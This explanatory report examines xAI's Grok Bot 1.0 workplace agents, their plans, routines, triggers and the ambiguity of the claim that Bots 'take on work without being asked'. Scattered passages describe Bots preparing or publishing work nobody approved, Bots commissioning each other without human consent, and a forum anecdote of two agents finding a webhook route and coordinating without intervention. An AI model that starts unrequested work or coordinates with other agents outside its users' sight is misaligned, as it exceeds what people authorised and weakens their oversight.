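# Grok Bot 1.0 and work that AI agents take on without being asked

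## What Grok Bot is and what version 1.0 changed

Grok Bot is a workplace product from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot. A subscriber gets one or more AI agents, which xAI calls Bots, and gives them office work such as sorting email, updating a sales database or building a slide deck. xAI released a beta to some paying customers in August 2026 and version 1.0 in November. The company signed its pages SpaceXAI for part of that year and later SpaceXSI, which is the name on the release announcement, *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026). In the announcement's subheading, xAI advertised Bots that "take on work without being asked".

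### How a Bot differs from a chatbot

A chatbot takes a message, writes a reply and stops. An AI agent runs on the same kind of language model, but it plans the steps of a task, uses tools such as a browser or a mailbox, and acts. eWeek drew this distinction in *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer*. If a user asks to move Friday's design review to two o'clock, a chatbot can write an email for the user to send, while an agent with access to the user's mailbox can also address the email and send it.

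With many agents, the user still opens a session, gives the agent a task and watches it work, and then the session ends. xAI's designers wanted to get away from this. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) defines Bots as "persistent agents with their own identity, memory, runtime, and tools" (the runtime is the environment in which the software runs). Grok Bot shows a list of named Bots instead of the list of old conversations found in a chatbot app. A user who returns the next day finds the same Bot, with its record of earlier work. Each Bot has its own memory, so a legal Bot can hold the history of a dispute while a finance Bot holds years of accounts. Tools and saved skills belong to the account, and all its Bots can use them. xAI set practical limits of roughly 50 Bots per account and six per group chat.

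A Bot uses the user's applications either through a plugin, which gives it a fixed set of operations inside an app such as Gmail or Notion, or by opening the website in a browser and clicking through it as a person would. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) says that a Bot starts with no access and can use only the accounts the user signs it into.

The work happens on a computer in the cloud, so it continues after the user closes the laptop. In its enterprise and design posts, published on the same day in September, xAI wrote that each Bot has its own computer, but according to SpaceXAI's documentation, *Grok Bot*, last updated on 19 November, all of a user's Bots share one. The documentation is more reliable here, and it matches an independent guide. Copes, in *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, describes a single Linux virtual machine per user, on which each Bot has its own screen but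 all of them use the same files, browser cookies and logged-in sessions. Creating a second Bot therefore doesn't keep it away from the accounts that the first one uses.

The primary Bot is the user's main contact. It checks in without being asked, coordinates the user's other Bots and can report on what all of them are doing. The role grew out of how people used the product. Some early users had set up a "Chief of Staff" Bot to direct several specialist Bots so that they didn't have to brief each one themselves.

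Several colleagues can share a Team Bot. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) describes building it around a role or a workflow, with the files, instructions and app connections that the role needs. Colleagues can talk to it in a Slack channel, where everyone sees the answers, or in a private chat. According to Copes, each colleague's private chat usually runs on that colleague's own cloud computer.

A routine is a standing instruction that a Bot carries out on a schedule or after a specified event. For example, a Bot could summarize the inbox every weekday at eight.

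### The company's names and Cursor's part

xAI's *Latest news* dates SpaceX's purchase of xAI to 2 February 2026. By July, when Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), covered the release of the Grok 4.5 model, the company was calling itself SpaceXAI, had gone public and had bought Cursor, a start-up that makes AI coding tools. The first Grok Bot posts carry the SpaceXAI name, while the posts on Team Bots and version 1.0 carry SpaceXSI. The press did not switch at once: Parvez (2026), in *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing*, was still using the older name on 8 November. The developer is the same under all three names, and "xAI", which survives in the address of its website, will do for all of them.

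Much of Grok Bot runs through Cursor. Grok Bot launched while its maker and Cursor were merging, according to The Next Web's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work*. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* described it as apparently the first product of the merger. The download button on xAI's announcement fetches the app from Cursor's servers, and the administrator dashboard, sales form and security documentation are all on Cursor's website. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) recorded that Cursor's documentation had a set of Grok Bot pages by 1 September. Employers whose staff sign in through Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, two services that manage company logins, have to assign them "the Cursor app", according to the summary of xAI's setup guide in Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026).

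One developer, whose post appears in *Grok Bot* (Tsai, 2026), was guessing from outside but was "80% sure" that Cursor's people built Grok Bot and that the company rebranded it after the acquisition. xAI says that Grok Bot began as an internal prototype and spread through the company, which is compatible with that guess but does not confirm it. Businesses that buy Grok Bot manage it through Cursor's systems, and Cursor's terms also bear on it, most likely because of the merger.

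### From the beta to version 1.0

The beta opened on 11 August 2026, when SpaceXAI published *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026). xAI's staff had already been using Bots to process invoices, write up sales calls and reproduce software bugs. At first only subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium had access, on desktop computers and iPhones, and Constellation Research put the lowest price for access at $120 a month. Ten days later, in SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026), xAI added SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and the remaining Cursor Teams plans. Ordinary SuperGrok and Cursor Pro followed. The launch post lists these two plans in the version Tsai quoted on 28 September but not in the original, so xAI evidently revised the post after publishing it.

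The enterprise release came on 3 September. It included controls over access, networks and auditing, and existing Grok and Cursor enterprise customers got two free weeks. xAI said at the time that thousands of organisations had adopted Grok Bot, including Legora, Supermicro and ServiceTitan. It also wrote of "millions" of Bots, but left that word in square brackets, possibly because the figure still needed checking.

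Team Bots followed on 28 September, according to xAI. The fullest chronology for October is in *Grok Bot大升级，AI同事开始抢活干* (roughly, "Big Grok Bot upgrade: AI colleagues start grabbing work"), from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost. According to the article, on 2 October the primary Bot became able to find tasks and offer to do them. On 11 October Bots got their own email addresses and could make authorised purchases, and on 22 October xAI added Pages, which are reports and dashboards that a user and a Bot edit together. By the end of the month, users could send a post on X to a Bot by tagging @bot under it.

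Sources disagree about the release date of version 1.0. xAI's announcement is dated 2 November, but TMTPost, writing on 12 November, said the version came out early that morning. This report uses 2 November because the developer's own date deserves more weight, particularly as TMTPost also differs from xAI on the date of Team Bots, which it places on 26 September. Some doubt remains, since xAI may have released the version in stages or dated the page before the public could see it. Copes says only that Grok Bot left beta in November. By 29 November, Kevin Kaminski was describing version 1.3.0 in Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026).

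### What was new in 1.0

xAI announced three improvements. Bots became "multiplayer", meaning that colleagues can share them and bring them into Slack, Microsoft Teams and video calls. They became "proactive", able to recognise work that needs doing and offer to take it on. And they became more capable: faster, more reliable in the browser, better at documents and presentations, and cheaper to run.

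Customers already had much of this. Team Bots and their use in Slack dated from September, and the primary Bot's offers were a month old, if TMTPost's date is right. xAI had advertised the idea even earlier, telling customers in SpaceXAI's launch post of 11 August that Bots would in time pick up work before anyone needed to ask. Version 1.0 therefore made an existing feature the main selling point, and anyone who had used a primary Bot in October had probably already seen it.

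According to TMTPost, version 1.0 added video meetings, Microsoft Teams, shared sign-in to applications, and a review step for what Team Bots learn. When a Team Bot picks up new knowledge or skills from an ordinary member, an owner or administrator must approve them before they reach the rest of the team.

The most visible addition is the Bot's ability to join meetings. The user pastes a Google Meet, Zoom or Microsoft Teams link into the chat and approves a confirmation card. The host then admits the Bot, which is labelled in the call as transcribing. It cannot speak, but it replies in the meeting chat when participants write to it by name, and afterwards it posts a summary and a list of action items. xAI had already included a "meeting stand-in" that joins calls and takes notes in SpaceXAI's list of jobs that Bots were doing on 21 August. Presumably those Bots joined through the browser,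 and 1.0 made joining calls a supported feature.

xAI's claim that Bots became more capable is the hardest to assess. As TMTPost pointed out at the time, the company gave no overall success rate, measured gain in speed or before-and-after comparison of resource use.

### Plans and availability

Parvez's description of the subscriptions as a "jumble" is fair, because Grok Bot now belongs to a family of plans that also covers Cursor, the Grok apps and X. The table takes its tiers and feature limits from Copes and its prices from TMTPost.

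| Plan | Monthly price | Grok Bot | Meetings | Team Bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free and Plus | – | One-time trial only | No | No |
| Premium, individual | $30 | Yes | No | No |
| Super, individual | $100 | Yes | No | No |
| Ultra, individual | $200 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Team seat (Premium, Super or Ultra) | $30, $100 or $200 per member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enterprise | Through the sales team | Yes | If an administrator turns them on | Yes |

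An individual on the most expensive plan can therefore bring a Bot into a meeting but cannot share a Team Bot. Subscribers to the older Cursor plans from Pro up keep their access, as do those on SuperGrok, SuperGrok Plus and SuperGrok Heavy. SuperGrok Lite does not include Grok Bot. The trial is a single usage credit that expires after seven days, and one large task can use it up.

During the beta, xAI gave Grok Bot an allowance separate from the customer's Grok and Cursor usage. The current plans have one weekly pool for all three, and a customer who uses it up can buy more with prepaid credit. TMTPost describes a Reddit user with a small content business who had set up 21 Bots on an Ultra plan, including a general manager, four researchers and an auditor. He spent about $180 beyond his subscription in one day and $325 in the month. He could not work out what each Bot had spent, even though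 one of them was assigned to manage costs. He suspected that much of the money had gone on Bots messaging one another, handing over tasks and rereading the company rules.

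## What xAI means by "without being asked"

xAI described the same feature in two ways in the 1.0 announcement. Bots "take on work without being asked" according to the subheading, but a few lines further down SpaceXSI wrote only that they "offer to take it on". A user who believes the subheading might come back from lunch to find that a Bot has done a job nobody gave it. A user who believes the body text would come back to a question. The company's other posts and its documentation don't settle the matter: some passages fit the subheading, some fit the body text, and quite a few fit something in between.

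### The wording from August to November

xAI at first described initiative as something Bots would develop. In SpaceXAI's launch post of 11 August, xAI wrote that after a few tasks a Bot knows "when to ping versus keep going". It can follow up on threads the user dropped, nudge a stalled handoff and resume work from earlier conversations. Over time, Bots would be "picking up work before you need to ask". The passage does not mention Bots offering to do work before they start it. The closest xAI came to a rule about consent was its promise that Bots finish jobs end to end and come back only when something needs approval. It did not specify what needs approval.

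In its more modest documentation for the beta, SpaceXAI told users to message a Bot as they would a teammate and to give it "a task or function". So in August, SpaceXAI's marketing presented Bots that find their own work as a future prospect, while its instructions covered work that a person assigns.

In the design essay of 3 September, SpaceXAI wrote about "work that starts without a prompt", which sounds close to the later slogan. But its explanation is mostly about routines, which the user sets up in advance, so the user did ask for the work, perhaps weeks earlier. The designers then went a little further and predicted that more work may in time begin "without the user being present at all". In the enterprise post of the same day, SpaceXAI described a Bot coming back to the user when the work is done and when it needs a decision, but did not mention the Bot asking whether it should begin.

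In August, the opening line of the documentation described Bots as teammates "you can give real work to". By 7 November, after the primary Bot had begun to make offers, SpaceXSI was instead calling Grok Bot "your proactive AI teammate" in that line.

The 1.0 announcement had come out five days earlier, on 2 November. Its subheading is also the page's description, which search engines and social networks can show beneath a link, so some readers have probably seen only the stronger claim. The body text is itself ambiguous. After the sentence with the word "offer", SpaceXSI added that Bots can follow up on unfinished work, work out what the team will need and bring people in for decisions that need human judgment. The text mentions an offer only for new work, not for following up on old work. Bringing people in also implies that the Bot has been working without them.

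TMTPost gave the clearest statement of an ask-first rule ten days later, but cited no source for it. According to its article, the primary Bot makes most of the offers to help, it starts only once the user agrees, and sensitive operations still need the same approval as before. The same article also describes a Bot in charge of a product launch that notices the deadline is near, prepares materials and chases unfinished work on its own initiative. The two passages are consistent only if preparing materials doesn't count as starting.

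### Four cases and three stages

The phrase is unclear partly because "asked" can refer to a request for this task today, an instruction from last month, or a yes to something the Bot proposed. Suppose a supplier's contract runs out on Friday and somebody ought to write a renewal letter. If the user tells a Bot to write it, the letter is requested work. If the user said in March that the Bot should write such a letter whenever a contract has a week left, the Bot is working under a standing instruction. If nobody has mentioned contracts, and the Bot sees the date and asks whether to write the letter, it has made an offer. If nobody has mentioned contracts and the Bot writes the letter without asking, that is unrequested execution, which means carrying out a task that nobody requested, scheduled or accepted.

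A mock conversation in the design essay shows how easily a request can become a standing instruction. The user asks a Bot to check in with everyone. It messages three other Bots and reports that all is on track. The user then asks for the same thing every morning, and the Bot creates a routine called Morning Briefing. The user has asked for the next day's briefing, even though it will arrive without a new prompt and an advertiser could describe it as work done without being asked.

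When standing instructions are broad, it can be hard to tell whether a Bot is following them or doing unrequested execution. In SpaceXSI's *Create and manage Bots*, xAI advises users to start with the Bot's job, its sources and the limits of what it may do without approval. A user might write only "look after the Acme account". If the Bot later writes to Acme's head of purchasing, people could disagree about whether that was part of the job or the Bot had overstepped. xAI gives no test for deciding this, and perhaps no general test is possible, since people have the same argument about human employees.

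In a borderline example from the documentation overview, a Bot watches Slack for mentions of the user's name, starts on whatever a colleague asks for, such as marketing copy, and sends the user a draft to approve before it replies. The colleague made the request to the user, not to the Bot. The Bot's authority comes from the user's earlier decision to have it watch Slack, so it is working under a standing instruction, even though the user may not yet know about the colleague's request.

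How far the work has gone also matters. A Bot first reads mail, calendars or chat and concludes that a task needs doing. It may then prepare by gathering information and producing a draft, a list or a slide deck. Finally, it may act on the outside world by sending a message, publishing a post, buying something or changing a record that other people rely on. Cursor's *Grok Bot use cases* also separates preparing from acting, advising customers to start new roles with "read-and-prepare work" and to require approval for sending, publishing, purchasing and changes to live systems. In its sample prompt for sales, the Bot researches 25 accounts, scores them, finds up to three contacts at each and drafts the messages, then stops for review.

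A single task can belong to different cases at different stages. If a Bot writes the renewal letter unprompted and then asks whether to send it, the writing is unrequested execution and the question about sending is an offer. In a task like this, the announcement's subheading and body text can both be partly right.

### The September mock messages

The design essay includes a picture of the app's sidebar with ten short messages that xAI invented as examples of what a user might see there. Five of them concern how much work a Bot does before anyone agrees to it.

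| Bot | Message in brief | Already done | Left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keith | The customer Acme is "wobbling"; a Thursday check-in is in draft | Noticing and preparing | Sending or scheduling it |
| Justin | Eight introductions are in draft in the sales database | Preparing | Sending them |
| Kenny | The deck for Friday's all-hands meeting needs a yes | Preparing, most likely | Approving it |
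| John | The checkout crash is reproduced, with a write-up in the ticket | Preparing, and adding to a shared record | Nothing stated |
| Manuel | The launch post is live, with 200 impressions | Acting | Nothing stated |

Keith's message comes closest to what xAI later advertised. The Bot reports that Acme, a customer, is at risk and that it has already drafted a check-in, rather than asking whether the user wants one. If nobody had told Keith to watch Acme, then it prepared the check-in without a request. But Keith may well be an account-management Bot with that job. The picture does not include its instructions, so a standing instruction is at least as likely.

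Justin's eight introductions look more like a batch that somebody asked for. According to the message, they will stay in the database "till you send", so a person still has to send them. But sales colleagues normally share such a database, and one who opens a customer's record might find an introduction that the user has never read. Drafts are harmless mainly because nobody else sees them, and that depends on where the Bot puts them.

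Manuel has gone furthest, because the post is already public. If it contains a mistake, some of those 200 impressions included it. The message would be the same whether the user approved the text an hour earlier, a standing instruction let Manuel publish, or Manuel published without being asked.

None of the ten messages is clearly an offer, meaning a request for permission to begin. Kenny's comes closest, but it seems to be about a deck that already exists. The picture may lack offers because xAI's designers made it about a month before the primary Bot could make them. It is an illustration, so it is evidence of what the company considered good behaviour, but not of how often real Bots behave this way. Still, a Bot that returns with a finished draft was evidently part of the idea from early on, and nothing in the picture suggests that xAI thought the drafting needed permission.

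### The product-launch scenario

TMTPost retells a hypothetical example that xAI gave for version 1.0. While a team is preparing to launch a product, a Bot discovers that new customer research conflicts with the marketing direction the team is considering, and it raises this in the team's discussion. Once people settle on a direction, the Bot coordinates other Bots to revise the marketing material.

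The Bot had read the research, compared it with the plan and posted a warning before anyone agreed to anything. The warning is an action of a sort, because colleagues see it, but it is a small one that they can ignore. The revision depends on a human decision. On the whole, the word "offer" describes this better than the subheading does.

In TMTPost's retelling, the team decided what the marketing should say, and the coordination followed without anyone separately approving the Bot to rewrite it. Most colleagues would probably treat the permission as implied, but a team that had planned to give the rewrite to an agency, or to the person who wrote the first version, would have reason to object.

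The announcement also includes a picture of a Slack channel for a headphone launch, where the order of events is different. According to SpaceXSI's caption, Research Bot has feedback that it wants the marketing team to use in the advertising concepts, and it includes Copy Bot in the message. Copy Bot then makes a first attempt, and someone called Kenny thanks it. (Kenny is presumably a person this time, although one of the Bots in the September picture had the same name.) If the caption gives the whole exchange in order, one Bot asked for the work and another did it without waiting for a person's consent, and Kenny only thanked it afterwards. A first pass at advertising copy is preparation, so nothing has reached the public. A milder interpretation is that Copy Bot volunteered for the first pass and Kenny's thanks meant yes. Somebody may also have told Research Bot beforehand to pass feedback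 along.

A request from another Bot shouldn't count as being asked, at least when the issue is human consent, because two Bots could otherwise authorise each other's ideas indefinitely. SpaceXSI's *Message and collaborate* explains that a Bot can message another Bot, which wakes, handles the request and may reply later. xAI has no switch to prevent this and tells users to instruct their Bots not to do it. If a Bot "keeps starting new work", xAI advises users to open its chat and ask it to stop, which suggests that Bots sometimes start work nobody wanted.

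The Slack setting also limits the reach of TMTPost's ask-first rule, because TMTPost attached the rule to the primary Bot and a Team Bot can't be anyone's primary Bot. But Team Bots also take the initiative. TMTPost reports that they follow group discussions and propose to take on tasks, and *Giving every team a data scientist with Grok Bot* (Xu, 2026) describes a Team Bot at xAI that answers data questions in Slack channels and "contributes proactively to ongoing work". That phrase doesn't make clear whether the Bot contributes a comment, an offer or a finished analysis, or who in a shared channel would have to approve it.

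### The reading that fits best

Little evidence suggests that Bots routinely complete jobs nobody requested. The only support is the subheading and the promises about following up and nudging. The promises are some evidence, because a nudge to a colleague affects someone besides the user, and the user may not have requested it. But reminding someone about work already under way is very different from taking on a new project.

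The opposite idea, that a Bot does nothing until somebody agrees, fits the word "offer" and TMTPost's account of the primary Bot, but not the launch materials that a Bot prepares as a deadline approaches. It is also hard to reconcile with Keith's draft and Copy Bot's first pass.

The documents best support a reading between these two. Bots look for work freely, sometimes prepare it on their own initiative, and usually stop before anything reaches the outside world. xAI's default for messages supports this reading, since Bots draft outgoing messages for the user to review unless the user turns that off for a particular Bot. A more accurate subheading would have been "Spots work, may start on it, and usually checks before sending."

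One xAI rule does make consent depend on whether the user asked. According to SpaceXSI, email from a Bot's own address "that you didn't request in chat" always waits as a draft. The example is an email from a routine, so xAI treats work under a standing instruction the same way as work that nobody requested. The rule governs only whether the Bot may send the email, not whether it may write it.

The documentation has no general rule on whether a Bot should ask before preparing work, and several passages can be read either way. The primary Bot "checks in with you on its own", in the words of SpaceXSI, which could mean a question, a status report or a finished draft. After a voice call that leaves work to do, a Bot may follow up with "next steps or results". Next steps would still be a proposal, but results would mean the Bot had already done the work. Existing Bots can also "suggest or create"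 a new Bot when a job needs a long-term owner, and they might create one without asking. xAI advises users who want to keep the list small to have Bots ask before creating several. The company is explicit only about memory, where a Bot decides for itself what is worth saving and "doesn't ask first."

Unrequested preparation has drawbacks even when the user throws the draft away. Every Bot reply counts towards the account's usage, including messages between Bots, so a Bot that drafts on its own initiative uses up an allowance the user may have wanted for something else. It also has to read the user's information. To write Acme a sensible check-in, Keith needs the correspondence with Acme, and perhaps the complaints and unpaid invoices too. A user might be happy for a Bot to read all that after they had agreed to the task, but less happy to learn that it had already done so.

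A user who wants the Bot to ask before it starts drafting has no obvious setting for this. SpaceXSI's *Settings and notifications*, updated on 13 November, covers the rules for which actions need approval, but it lists no setting for offers, check-ins or unrequested preparation. The user can tell the Bot in chat to ask first and to remember the instruction. xAI recommends backing safety boundaries with approvals and review rules "rather than memory alone". However, it describes those rules as governing a Bot's actions, and it has not made clear whether reading and drafting count as actions.

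## What sets a Bot to work

A language model does nothing until other software runs it, so all of a Bot's work begins with a trigger. The trigger can be a person's message, a scheduled time, an event in another application, a message from another Bot, or the primary Bot's own check-in. A user can usually trace the work back to words that somebody wrote. The check-in is different because xAI built it into the product, and xAI has published very little about how it works.

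| Trigger | Who sets the condition | When | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | The user, or a colleague if it is a Team Bot | On the spot | As specific as the message |
| Schedule | Usually the user | Days or months before | Exact about the time, often looser about the work |
| Outside event | Usually the user, though somebody else's action then meets it | Days or months before | Anything from one phrase in one channel to every message in Slack |
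| Another Bot | The Bot that sends the message | On the spot | Up to the sending Bot |
| Check-in | xAI and the primary Bot | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

### Messages from people

In its August launch post, xAI said a user could set Grok Bot to work by simply sending a message, whereas some other tools make customers build workflows first. A message is still the most direct trigger, and users can also send one during a task. According to SpaceXSI, a direct message from the user takes priority over background work and can change what the Bot is doing.

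In a group chat, the Bots decide among themselves which one should respond to a message, unless the user picks one by typing @ and its name. Anyone in a Slack channel can give work to a Team Bot there, even if someone else set it up.

### Schedules

A user creates a routine by asking for it in chat. The Bot turns a phrase such as "every 2 hours" into a saved schedule. It can misunderstand, so xAI's *Skills and routines*, last updated on 19 November, tells users to open the new routine and check the "When to run" line. A daily 8:00 a.m. routine created at 8:05 first runs the next morning. Unless the user fixes a time zone in the settings, the schedule follows the one on their computer, so a briefing meant for the London office could shift when its owner flies to New York.

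A routine's time is easy to specify. xAI's sample routine also includes the saved instructions to follow, the accounts to check and the place to post the result. Under this routine, the Bot must not contact customers, and if the data is missing, it must report a failure instead of using old figures. Many users will probably write something shorter. xAI advises users to run the job manually once and to automate it only when it works reliably.

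In the September design essay, SpaceXAI wrote that the user "defines the work once". This is convenient, but the instruction stays the same while the business changes. xAI recommends testing a routine again when a website or file format changes, but gives no similar reminder to a user who wrote an instruction in March and no longer wants the work in November.

Users don't write every routine themselves. SpaceXSI explains that if a product is sold out, a shopper can choose "Notify me" and the Bot sets up a routine to watch for it. A shared Bot template includes the original Bot's routines, so a person who adds it can end up with conditions written by a stranger. Duplicating a Bot on an iPhone also copies its routines. SpaceXSI's guide to templates and copies doesn't specify whether these routines arrive switched on or paused, so new owners would do well to check.

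A user's calendar can also serve as a Bot's schedule. According to TMTPost, a Bot connected to the calendar can join planned meetings automatically. A colleague who adds a meeting to it may therefore bring in the Bot as well as the user.

### Events in other applications

Without event triggers, a Bot has to keep checking for whatever it should react to. In August, one user on Cursor's support forum tried to create a trigger, which crashed part of the app. The user then had the Bot check Slack every minute to avoid missing messages from staff, and called this "a workaround, not a product". Most of the 1,440 checks a day presumably found nothing.

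When a trigger is working, another application notifies Grok Bot that something has happened. The triggers xAI lists are Slack messages, emails to the Bot's own address, and events in GitHub (which stores code), Linear (which tracks tasks), Sentry (which reports software errors) and PagerDuty (which alerts engineers to incidents). A routine responds only to events that happen after somebody creates it, so the Bot doesn't work through old messages.

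The user writes the condition that starts a Bot, but it is met by a machine or another person, who often doesn't know about the Bot. How much this matters depends on how narrow the condition is. The examples in SpaceXAI's design essay range from a comment containing "/fix", which is close to a command, to any issue event in all projects, which could start the Bot whenever anyone changes anything about a task.

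In Slack, a routine can start when someone mentions the Bot, when someone uses a chosen word or phrase, when the user reacts to a message, or when any message is posted. The trigger can cover one channel or all of Slack. These triggers run through an integration on the user's Cursor account, which is separate from the Slack app that a Bot uses to read and post. Without that integration, a Bot can still read and post in Slack, but activity there can't start a routine.

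Applications that aren't on the list can start a routine through a webhook, a web address to which another program can send a message when something happens. The user asks the Bot to add a webhook to a routine, then copies the address and a secret key into the other program. When that program sends a request with the right key, Grok Bot starts a run and replies with the standard code 200. The reply means only that the run has begun, and the Bot may still fail to finish the job.

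Anyone who has the webhook's key can start the routine. The request can also carry data, which the Bot receives along with the user's instruction. In a guide for Hookdeck, Wilson recommends placing the company's service between the sender and the Bot to check where events come from and discard those that shouldn't start the Bot. Hookdeck sells this service, but xAI's webhook instructions do cover only the address and the key, and describe no filter for incoming requests.

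xAI warns against broad listeners such as "every new message", for three reasons: they create noise, they use up the customer's allowance, and they make it more likely that the Bot acts on something irrelevant. The cost alone can be serious. A trigger on a busy Slack channel can use a week's allowance in a day, because the Bot has to run before it can find that a message has nothing to do with it.

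### The "needs repro" example

xAI's own model of a narrow rule comes from customer support. "Repro" is short for reproducing a bug, which means making the fault happen again so that engineers can study it. The user tells the Bot to watch a Slack channel called #customer-escalations for messages that contain both a link to a support ticket and the phrase "needs repro". The Bot should then open the ticket, reproduce the fault in staging (a test copy of the software) and post what it finds in its chat with the user. It may not post back to Slack without approval.

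Suppose a support worker writes in the channel that a customer can't check out, adds the ticket link and ends with "needs repro". Slack's notification starts the routine. The Bot reads the ticket, tries the same purchase in staging, and posts its evidence in the user's chat. The user may have written the rule weeks ago and be asleep now, and the support worker may think the request went to the engineers. Neither of them asked for this particular investigation, but the user's rule clearly covers it.

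The rule tests for a phrase and a ticket link, probably at different stages. The Slack options that xAI lists include a channel and a phrase but no check for a ticket link. If that list is complete, the Bot has to look for the link after it has started. A message with the phrase but no link would then still start a run, even if the Bot rightly did nothing more.

A message can also contain the phrase without asking for the work. "No longer needs repro, we fixed it yesterday", with a link to the ticket, passes both tests. A capable model would very likely notice the problem, but under the rule as written it should go ahead. A team could avoid most of these mistakes by choosing a phrase that nobody uses in ordinary conversation, as programmers do with "/fix".

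The limits on the work matter as much as the trigger. The Bot uses a test system, so a mistake there shouldn't affect customers, and it reports to one person. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* gives a shorter version of the same example, which still tells the Bot to post its findings in the user's chat but leaves out the ban on posting to Slack. Someone who copied that version would have to remember to add the ban.

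### Version 1.4.0 and the age of event triggers

Event triggers were at least three months old when reports of version 1.4.0, from around 1 December 2026, presented them as new. Tech Dev Notes recorded routines in the first Grok Bot documentation on 11 August, the forum user was struggling with a Slack trigger that month, and the design essay of 3 September pictured a long list of events from Slack, GitHub and incident alerts. By early September, when Wilson was writing, the built-in triggers already covered Slack, code repositories, Microsoft Teams, Linear, Sentry and PagerDuty, and webhooks had been added that week. Email was in the documentation by 19 November, so every kind of event trigger described above predates the December release.

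An earlier version of xAI's *Skills and routines* described events as available only "where supported", and xAI often releases features to some accounts before others. A customer who first saw the option after installing 1.4.0 could reasonably have mistaken it for a new one.

The phone apps have their own version numbers, which adds to the confusion. Tech Dev Notes' *Version Tracker* (2026) reports that the iPhone app reached 1.4.0 on 28 August, with faster loading and smoother scrolling among the changes. xAI was documenting version 1.18 of the phone apps by mid-November, but at the end of that month Kaminski was still writing about 1.3.0, presumably a version of the desktop app.

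It is unclear what the December version did change. It may have repaired or extended the triggers, or made them easier to find. xAI's *Troubleshooting* refers users to a changelog for product changes, but no public entry for this version has been found, and the user guides that describe triggers predate the release.

### Limits and controls on routines

A Bot can own up to 50 routines, and their schedules must be at least five minutes apart. All of a user's routines together can run up to 300 times an hour, and any one of them up to 200 times.

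A routine that runs every five minutes runs 12 times an hour, so only 25 of them reach the user's overall limit, and a single Bot with all 50 would need twice what the account allows. The limit of 200 runs an hour mainly matters for routines triggered by events, since a five-minute schedule stays far below it. Even with that limit, a badly chosen trigger could start a Bot every 18 seconds. These limits would stop a runaway process from growing without end, but they are much too high to keep a Bot from using up a customer's weekly allowance.

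Runs beyond either limit fail, and Grok Bot doesn't retry them. If the routine handles customer complaints, somebody has to notice the failure and start the run by hand. xAI also acknowledges a fault in which runs fail because of a limit shared by all Grok Bot routines, even though the user's routines are well below their own limits.

The app keeps records of the last 20 runs of each routine. The phone app marks each run as running, succeeded or failed and gives a reason for failures. Twenty runs cover four weeks of a weekday briefing but only six minutes of a routine that runs 200 times an hour, so a user who suspects a bad trigger should check the records soon.

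Some routines have a Test button on the desktop. Pressing it runs the routine for real, so it can change files, use websites and operate connected applications. xAI recommends using harmless inputs and requiring approval for anything that changes data. If there is no Test button, the user can ask the Bot to do the same work once in chat and then check the first scheduled run.

The user can pause or resume a routine with the switch beside it in the Bot's details on the desktop, or with the "Active" setting on the phone. To change a routine's instruction, the user asks the Bot in chat. Deleting a routine permanently stops its future runs, and deleting a Bot removes all the routines it owns. Hiding a Bot from the sidebar doesn't stop or remove its routines. SpaceXSI notes that hidden Bots stay active, so a user who hides one may keep paying for its work.

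The owner of a routine on a Team Bot can also keep it private or run it for everyone who has access to the Bot.

After a user has been away for a long time, Grok Bot may ask whether to keep their routines running and pause them if nobody answers. xAI presents this as a way to control unattended usage but doesn't say how long the absence must be. The pause helps someone who has forgotten about a daily report, but it could also stop a report that a team depends on while its owner is on leave. Users can't rely on it as a safeguard because xAI says only that Grok Bot "may" do this.

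### Messages from other Bots

When a Bot starts work because another Bot has messaged it, the condition is whatever the first Bot decided at the time. A person's request often began the chain of messages, but the receiving Bot may be several steps away from that person's words. Each step makes it harder to tell how specific the original request was.

SpaceXSI advises users to name one owner for each stage of a job, because parallel handoffs lead to duplicate work. In its sample message for a group chat, a research Bot gathers material, a writing Bot drafts and a third Bot reviews, and none of them may publish. The user sets this sequence in advance, and the Bots' messages only pass the work from one stage to the next. A Bot that decides on its own to involve another Bot has no such plan to follow.

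xAI does limit handoffs according to whom a Bot is acting for. A personal Bot answering in a shared Slack channel can't message other Bots, because it isn't acting for any one person there. A Team Bot in the same channel can, but only the Bots that belong to whoever mentioned it. If Maria mentions the Team Bot, it can wake Maria's Bots and not those of everyone reading the channel. This keeps each chain tied to a person, though Maria may not have expected a question in Slack to set her own Bots to work.

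Agents made by other companies can start a Bot too. A second user in the Cursor forum discussion had connected Grok Bot to another agent, called Hermes. Hermes could wake the Bot through a Cursor webhook, but no data came through with the signal. The user said the two agents found this route themselves and then agreed on how to proceed without intervention. This is one person's anecdote from the beta, but it illustrates how agents can coordinate through a trigger that a person set up for another purpose.

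### The primary Bot's check-in

A primary Bot can check in without anyone asking for it, scheduling it or connecting it to an event. Something must still start the model, perhaps a timer or a change in the user's accounts, and xAI's engineers must have chosen that trigger. Once running, the Bot has to judge, without a rule from the user, whether anything is worth raising.

More is known about what the Bot takes into account. TMTPost, summarising xAI's description, lists the user's goals and priorities and the existing context of a project, and elsewhere in the article adds progress, deadlines and past discussions. In the 1.0 announcement, SpaceXSI mentions unfinished tasks and what a team will need next. Neither account explains how the Bot weighs a close deadline against a low priority, or which applications it searches for this information.

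A Bot's memory is a likely source of the work it takes on without being asked. According to SpaceXSI, this memory includes the user's preferences, rules the user has asked the Bot to keep, and a dated log of what the two have worked on. The log could help with unfinished tasks. For example, if the user asked for a draft budget on Tuesday and never came back to it, the primary Bot could raise it on Thursday. xAI hasn't confirmed whether check-ins use the log, or whether the Bot also looks through new email and calendar entries each time.

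If Thursday passes and the Bot doesn't mention the budget, it may have considered the draft and decided not to interrupt, or the check-in may never have run. With a routine, the user could look at the run history. xAI documents no such history for check-ins, so the user has no obvious way to tell which happened.

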